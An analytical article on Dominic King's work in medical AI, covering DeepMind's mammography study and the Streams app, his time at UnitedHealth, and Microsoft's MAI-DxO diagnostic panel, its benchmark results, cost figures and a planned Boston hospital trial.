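Two radiologists read each mammogram in the NHS, and the British figures compare the software with only the first. The software was about as accurate as the final decision the two reached together, which determines a patient's care, but no better. Its main attraction for the NHS was therefore that it could save work. In a simulation, the researchers used it as the second reader and called in a second human only when it disagreed with the first reader. This cut the second reader's workload by 88% without making the results measurably worse. That matters in a country short of radiologists, but a simulation can't show how the first reader would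 behave knowing that the second was a machine.

The researchers also gave 500 of the American cases to six radiologists. The software beat all six, and it beat their average by 11.5 points on a measure that combines false positives and false negatives. According to King's slide, it beat "all human readers by an absolute margin of 11.5%", but that margin applies only to the average. The figure does not mean that the software found 11.5% more cancers.

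In October 2020 *Nature* published a critical response by Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues, *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*. They objected that the Google team had not released its code or trained model and had left out settings needed to rebuild the system. Without these, they argued, other scientists could not check the result or build on it. They also wanted the data to be more widely available.

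McKinney and colleagues published more of the settings and replied that most of the software components were already public. They said the rest was mostly for running the training on Google's own computers and would be of little use to anyone else. The scans belonged to other institutions, though researchers could apply for access to the British ones. The team also warned that people might misuse medical software released without a regulator's approval.

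The reply is convincing about the scans, which Google had no right to publish, but less so about the model. Google could have let a few outside groups run the trained network on their own mammogram archives, under contract and with no risk to any patient. That would have been a better check than reading a longer description of the method.

Later trials of AI in breast screening have mostly been encouraging. The most encouraging was MASAI, a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women that used a different company's software. AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers, with 44% less reading by radiologists and no significant rise in false positives.

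### The end of Streams

King left Google in October 2020, according to a financial disclosure in his slides. He had been UK lead for about 13 months after the transfer.

Google broke up its health division in August 2021. In June, it had moved more than 130 of the division's roughly 700 staff to its search and Fitbit teams, and Feinberg had just resigned to run Cerner, an electronic health records company. Lovett reported in *Google dismantles health division in strategy overhaul* that the health AI researchers would answer to the head of search and AI, while the chief medical officer, Karen DeSalvo, and the clinical staff would answer to the chief legal officer. Google said it was still investing in health across the company.

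A few days later, news came out that Google was withdrawing Streams. Olsen reported in *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams* that Google said it had made the decision before the reorganisation and wanted to concentrate on a single product for clinicians. That product was Care Studio, a tool for searching patients' records that some American hospitals were testing. Google didn't give a date for the decision, so it is unclear whether King was involved.

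By then nearly all the NHS trusts had reportedly stopped using Streams. The Royal Free still had it and expected to keep it for the near future. The Royal Free's original five-year partnership, which dated from November 2016, was almost over, so Google would soon have needed to negotiate new terms for an app with hardly any users. That may have contributed to the decision, although Google did not say so.

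The move therefore failed to achieve its aim. DeepMind had given up its independence from Google in health, and much of the public trust that went with it, so that Streams could reach far more hospitals, but Streams lost most of the few it had. It also never became the AI-powered assistant that King and his co-authors had described in 2018, and it still relied on the NHS algorithm when Google withdrew the app. King was not entirely to blame, since he had left ten months earlier, but the hospitals' lack of interest was already visible in 2019, while he was in charge.

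### UnitedHealth Group

King next worked for UnitedHealth Group, a very large American company that sells health insurance and also provides medical care and technology through a business called Optum. The 2021 slides list him as senior vice president of the Center for Advanced Clinical Solutions at OptumHealth, the part of Optum that treats patients. *AI for Clinicians*, an OptumHealth Education course he co-chaired that year, shortens the center's name to "Clinical Solutions". His later profiles use vaguer descriptions. The King's Fund says he ran "a clinical technologies group", and CES's *Dominic King* calls it a "clinical solutions group". These are probably all the same team.

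King had started at UnitedHealth Group by the end of 2021. The date he left is not public, but Fortune (2025) reported that Suleyman hired him at Microsoft in December 2024, so he may have spent up to four years at UnitedHealth. There is hardly any public record of what his group built, how large it was or whether its work helped patients.

The "AI chasm" in the title of King's slides is the gap between a scientifically sound algorithm and one that is useful in practice. King told clinicians that AI had not yet improved care or reduced costs on a large scale, and that fitting an algorithm into the way people work was half the challenge. He said that there had been remarkably little testing of medical AI on new patients as they came in, and that systems would probably perform worse in the clinic than they had in research. He also advised training them on data that represented the patients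 they would be used for.

This was good advice, and much more cautious than his 2019 forecast for the NHS. He was less careful in presenting his own results. His slide on the kidney-injury study gives the model's success rate for the most severe cases, but leaves out how many episodes it missed and how many false alerts it gave. Clinicians would also have needed those figures to decide whether to trust such a system.

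## Microsoft AI: consumer health and machine diagnosis

Suleyman joined Microsoft in 2024 to run Microsoft AI, the division behind its consumer AI products. That December he hired King to lead a health team in London, which also recruited Christopher Kelly and others from DeepMind.

In the blog post *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025), King and the Microsoft researcher Harsha Nori wrote that Microsoft formed the new team because it was seeing more than 50 million health-related sessions a day on products such as its search engine, Bing, and its AI assistant, Copilot. A session might be a first question about knee pain or a late-night search for a clinic, so the figure shows that people want health information and help finding care. It doesn't explain why the team's best-known work is software for diagnosing rare and difficult hospital cases, which few of those people will ever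 need.

Copilot Health is closer to the original purpose. It uses a person's medical records, laboratory results and data from more than 50 kinds of wearable device to give personal advice. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Pushes Toward ‘Medical Superintelligence’ in Healthcare* says the results come from over 50,000 American hospitals, but that figure must include clinics and other providers, since the country has only about 6,000 hospitals. Microsoft says the product is not meant to diagnose.

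Microsoft is also training a medical AI model with Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. Mayo will use it internally first. Suleyman plans to release it in 2027 and hopes it will forecast how a patient's record is likely to develop. King had similar hopes for DeepMind's kidney-injury model in 2019. As head of consumer health, he presumably has some responsibility for Copilot Health, but his role in either project is unclear.

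### How MAI-DxO works

The team's main research project is the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO. It has a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, simulate a panel of five doctors working on one case. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and a new test for it, SDBench. King and Suleyman were among the paper's 15 authors.

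Most earlier tests of medical AI supplied all the facts at once. In SDBench, a doctor or an AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient and has to find out the rest. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, holds the full case file and releases findings only on request. If the file doesn't include a test, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. The researchers added this because in pilots the answer "Not Available" had revealed which lines of enquiry were wrong.

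One of the cases shows how the panel works:

1. The panel started with a short summary of a patient who was in hospital for alcohol withdrawal.
2. "Dr. Hypothesis" keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses. In the first round it flagged, from the timing, that the patient might have taken something toxic in the hospital.
3. The panel debated what to do next. "Dr. Test-Chooser" proposes up to three tests that would best separate the leading diagnoses, and "Dr. Challenger" looks for evidence against the favourite. "Dr. Checklist" checks the panel's reasoning for consistency.
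4. "Dr. Stewardship" checks costs by asking whether a cheaper step would give the same information. Here a question would do, so the panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The patient admitted having swallowed some.
5. The panel ordered a test for toxic alcohols, which showed raised acetone. The body produces acetone when it breaks down the alcohol in some sanitisers.
6. The panel gave its final diagnosis, which was correct. The total bill was $795.

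MAI-DxO can also run a budget tracker that prices each test before the panel orders it, so the panel can decide against it, but the researchers did not use the tracker in this case. When they gave the same case to OpenAI's o3 model without the panel, o3 settled on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431.

Nori and colleagues chose this case because it shows the panel at its best. The same version of MAI-DxO spent an average of $4,735 per case.

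### The first results

The 304 cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them because they are difficult and instructive. Another language model, the Judge, compared each diagnosis with the published one and marked it from 1 to 5. A mark of 4 or 5 counted as correct, because the patient's treatment would have been largely the same. The marking looks sound, since Microsoft's own doctors re-marked 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with the Judge on only five.

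For comparison, the team recruited 21 doctors in Britain and the United States. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The results in June 2025 were:

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without reference works | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
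| Several MAI-DxO panels combined, with o3 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Microsoft publicised the 85.5% accuracy figure. King and Nori also wrote that MAI-DxO was more accurate than the doctors and cheaper. That is true of the budget version, which was right in 79.9% of cases. The version that reached 85.5% spent more than twice as much as the doctors, and a reader of the blog post could easily have thought that one system achieved both the 85.5% accuracy and the lower cost.

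The panel also added little accuracy to the best model. With no budget limit, it raised o3's score by 3.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, but it saved about $3,100 a case, which was. Weaker models gained more accuracy.

The doctors could not use search engines, textbooks or colleagues. The researchers banned searching because the cases are online and a doctor could have found the published answer. That was a reasonable precaution, but doctors do not normally work without these resources. The doctors in the study spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, although they had no time limit.

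*Microsoft to develop healthcare AI 'superintelligence'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, later quoted the claim that "human doctors max out at about 20%" on these cases. The claim is wrong because the doctors averaged 20% and the best scored 41%.

The AI models might have seen the cases in training. The researchers had set aside the 56 most recent cases, most of them published after the models' training data ended, and didn't run MAI-DxO on them until its design was final. It did about as well on these as on the rest, so memory probably doesn't explain the result. The doctors worked only on these 56 cases, while the AI scores in the table cover all 304. The AI tended to do slightly better on the recent cases, so this difference didn't work in its favor.

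### The *Science* paper

*Science* published a larger, peer-reviewed version of the study on 22 October 2026. MAI-DxO now ran mainly on GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. It diagnosed 83.2% of the 304 cases correctly, according to Antipov's *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* (2026), a Russian news report on the paper. Doctors who could use reference works and the internet were correct in 36.1% of cases, and doctors without them in 22.3%. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) described the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians.

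The new figure for doctors addresses part of the criticism of the first study. Access to reference works and the internet raised the doctors' figure by about 14 percentage points, but the AI still led by 47 points.

The researchers added 325 cases of patients admitted through emergency departments. MAI-DxO diagnosed 80.3% of them correctly, compared with 46.8% for doctors. This is arguably the more useful result, because these cases should be closer to a hospital's daily work than those a journal picks for their difficulty.

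Most of the advantage over doctors came from the underlying model. GPT-5 alone, with a short and simple prompt, scored 78.9% on the journal cases. It therefore accounted for about 43 of the 47 points between MAI-DxO and the doctors with references, and the panel for about four. Сизов's *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, gives figures for other models:

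| Model | Cases | Alone | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Journal | 46.4% | Almost 69% |
| GPT-5 | Journal | 78.9% | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Journal | 72% | Almost 87% |
| GPT-5 | Emergency | Little different | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Emergency | About 85% | About 85% |

The gain of about 15 points with GPT-5.5 may be weaker evidence for the panel than it looks, because GPT-5.5 alone did worse than the older GPT-5. The short prompt may have suited GPT-5.5 badly, in which case a better prompt might have recovered some of those points without a panel.

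Microsoft replied that gains in accuracy shrink as models approach the maximum score, and that the panel helps to balance accuracy against cost. The first point doesn't fit the emergency cases very well, because GPT-5 got about a fifth of them wrong. That left room to improve, unless many of those cases can't be solved from the file.

The second point is stronger, at least for the journal cases. GPT-5 alone cost about $8,400 per case. With the panel and no budget limit, the average was $5,431, still more than the doctors' $4,725. On a strict budget it fell to $1,303, and MAI-DxO still got 79.6% of the cases right, matching GPT-5's accuracy for less than a sixth of the cost. On emergency cases, however, the panel made little difference to GPT-5's costs either.

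These sums are estimates of what the patient's care would cost. Сизов describes them as the cost of running the AI, but that was about 15 cents per case in the 2025 study. For their estimates in that study, Nori and colleagues counted $300 for each visit to a doctor and took test prices from a large American health system's 2023 list. Antipov likewise describes the 2026 sums as the price of the tests ordered, and International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) calls them estimates made in a simulation. The estimates are useful for comparing approaches, but a hospital could not use them to predict savings, because prices vary widely and the estimates leave out things like the time doctors spend writing up results.

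### Objections and replies

In *AI vs doctors*, a post on the BMJ's website, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected that the first study took place in artificial conditions, without the complexity of actual practice. The second study let doctors use references, which dealt with one of their complaints, but other problems remain.

The doctors were generalists, hospital physicians and emergency doctors, and each worked alone. In practice, a family doctor who suspects a rare cancer refers the patient to a specialist, and several specialists may discuss a hard case together. King and Nori replied that no single doctor can cover the whole range of the journal's cases, whereas AI can combine breadth with depth. They are right, but hospitals don't ask one doctor to do this. The comparison is most relevant where a generalist has nobody to consult, and Nori and colleagues mention remote and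 poorly resourced clinics as a possible use. They also asked whether a whole hospital team would be a fairer comparison, but the 2026 study still did not include one.

The cases were also presented as text, so MAI-DxO did not have to examine anyone, interpret a scan itself or deal with a patient who forgot something important. A doctor at a bedside has to do all of that but can notice things that nobody wrote down, so the text format put the doctors in the study at a disadvantage too.

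Every patient in the journal cases had an illness that needed explaining, so the researchers couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a serious disease in a healthy person. This matters for a product that might one day serve Copilot's users, most of whom have nothing rare. False alarms had already been a weakness of the kidney-injury model that King worked on at DeepMind. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* raised this objection in the terms of an old medical saying: could the system find zebras (rare diseases) but not recognise horses (common ones)?

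The researchers did not study treatment or what happened to patients afterwards. Antipov adds that the *Science* paper's 15 authors all work for Microsoft and own its shares, and that nobody outside the company has repeated the study.

Microsoft has acknowledged most of these limits itself. Nori and colleagues wrote that they didn't know whether the gains would carry over to everyday conditions, and King and Nori said that regulators had not approved the system for clinical use. The two papers show convincingly that current language models can diagnose difficult cases from written records better than a generalist working alone, but they are much weaker evidence that a hospital needs MAI-DxO rather than a good language model with a well-written prompt.

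### Medical superintelligence

King and Nori used "medical superintelligence" in the title of their 2025 post but did not define it. That November, Suleyman described it as expert-level performance across all of diagnosis, and very capable planning and prediction in hospitals and clinics. Dastin reports in *Microsoft's Superintelligence Team to Target Medical Diagnosis* that Suleyman expected it within two or three years but said it still needed breakthroughs.

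Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), published on the same day as the *Science* paper, raised the standard for medical superintelligence to outperforming the strongest human-run health systems, both in medical reasoning and in coordinating care at every stage. Suleyman called the *Science* results a step towards this goal. They are a fairly small step, since a health system includes specialists, nurses, laboratories and follow-up appointments, while the study compared MAI-DxO with doctors working alone and did not test coordination of care.

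King usually makes a more practical case. He told TechCrunch that the biggest problem in healthcare is the growing gap between the demand for medical expertise and its supply. This is a good argument for medical AI in general but a weaker one for concentrating on the hardest diagnoses, because patients mostly feel the shortage when they wait for ordinary appointments. Reliable handling of common complaints would probably do more to close the gap.

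King told Fortune that "doctors aren’t going anywhere" and that AI would help them reach diagnoses and treatment plans faster but could not replace human connection. King and Nori wrote that doctors also have to deal with ambiguity and earn the trust of patients and families, and that AI should complement this work. They also expected AI to let patients manage some routine care themselves. If that happens, some patients will see a doctor less often, so AI may do more than complement doctors' work.

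King has consistently said that evidence from real clinics is needed. He and Nori called testing with health organisations "an essential step before any broader roll out", which fits the advice in his 2021 slides. As of October 2026, Microsoft was still preparing to test MAI-DxO on patients.

### The Boston study

The first such test will be at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will receive their normal care, including triage, tests, treatment and a decision on whether they can safely go home. Those who consent will also use MAI-DxO, and the researchers will compare its recommendations with those the doctors made independently. King said the study would cover emergency and urgent care and that he believed it would be the largest of its kind. He also said that patients come to a Boston emergency department on a Friday night with varied and complicated problems.

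Microsoft is not the first company to work with Beth Israel. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reported in April on a study by researchers at the hospital and Harvard Medical School, in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors. In October, Google published a clinical study with Beth Israel in which its AMIE system talked to patients during real visits while doctors supervised.

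The design is cautious and sensible. The patients' treatment does not depend on the AI, so a bad recommendation should do little harm. The study will include people who turn out to have nothing serious, so the researchers should be able to count false alarms. To do that properly, they will need to follow patients up after they leave, because a disagreement between MAI-DxO and a doctor doesn't show which of them was right. The study will presumably miss people who are too ill or confused to use the software, including some of those who most need a quick diagnosis.

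King told TechCrunch he expected the study to produce very convincing evidence on whether hospitals could use such systems more widely. That is probably too much to expect from this design. If MAI-DxO runs alongside normal care without changing it, the study can show whether its advice is good, but not whether patients do better when doctors receive that advice. The use of Streams at the Royal Free had already shown that doctors can receive good advice without their patients doing better. To find out whether MAI-DxO improves recovery, Microsoft would need a further trial in which some doctors see its recommendations and others don't.
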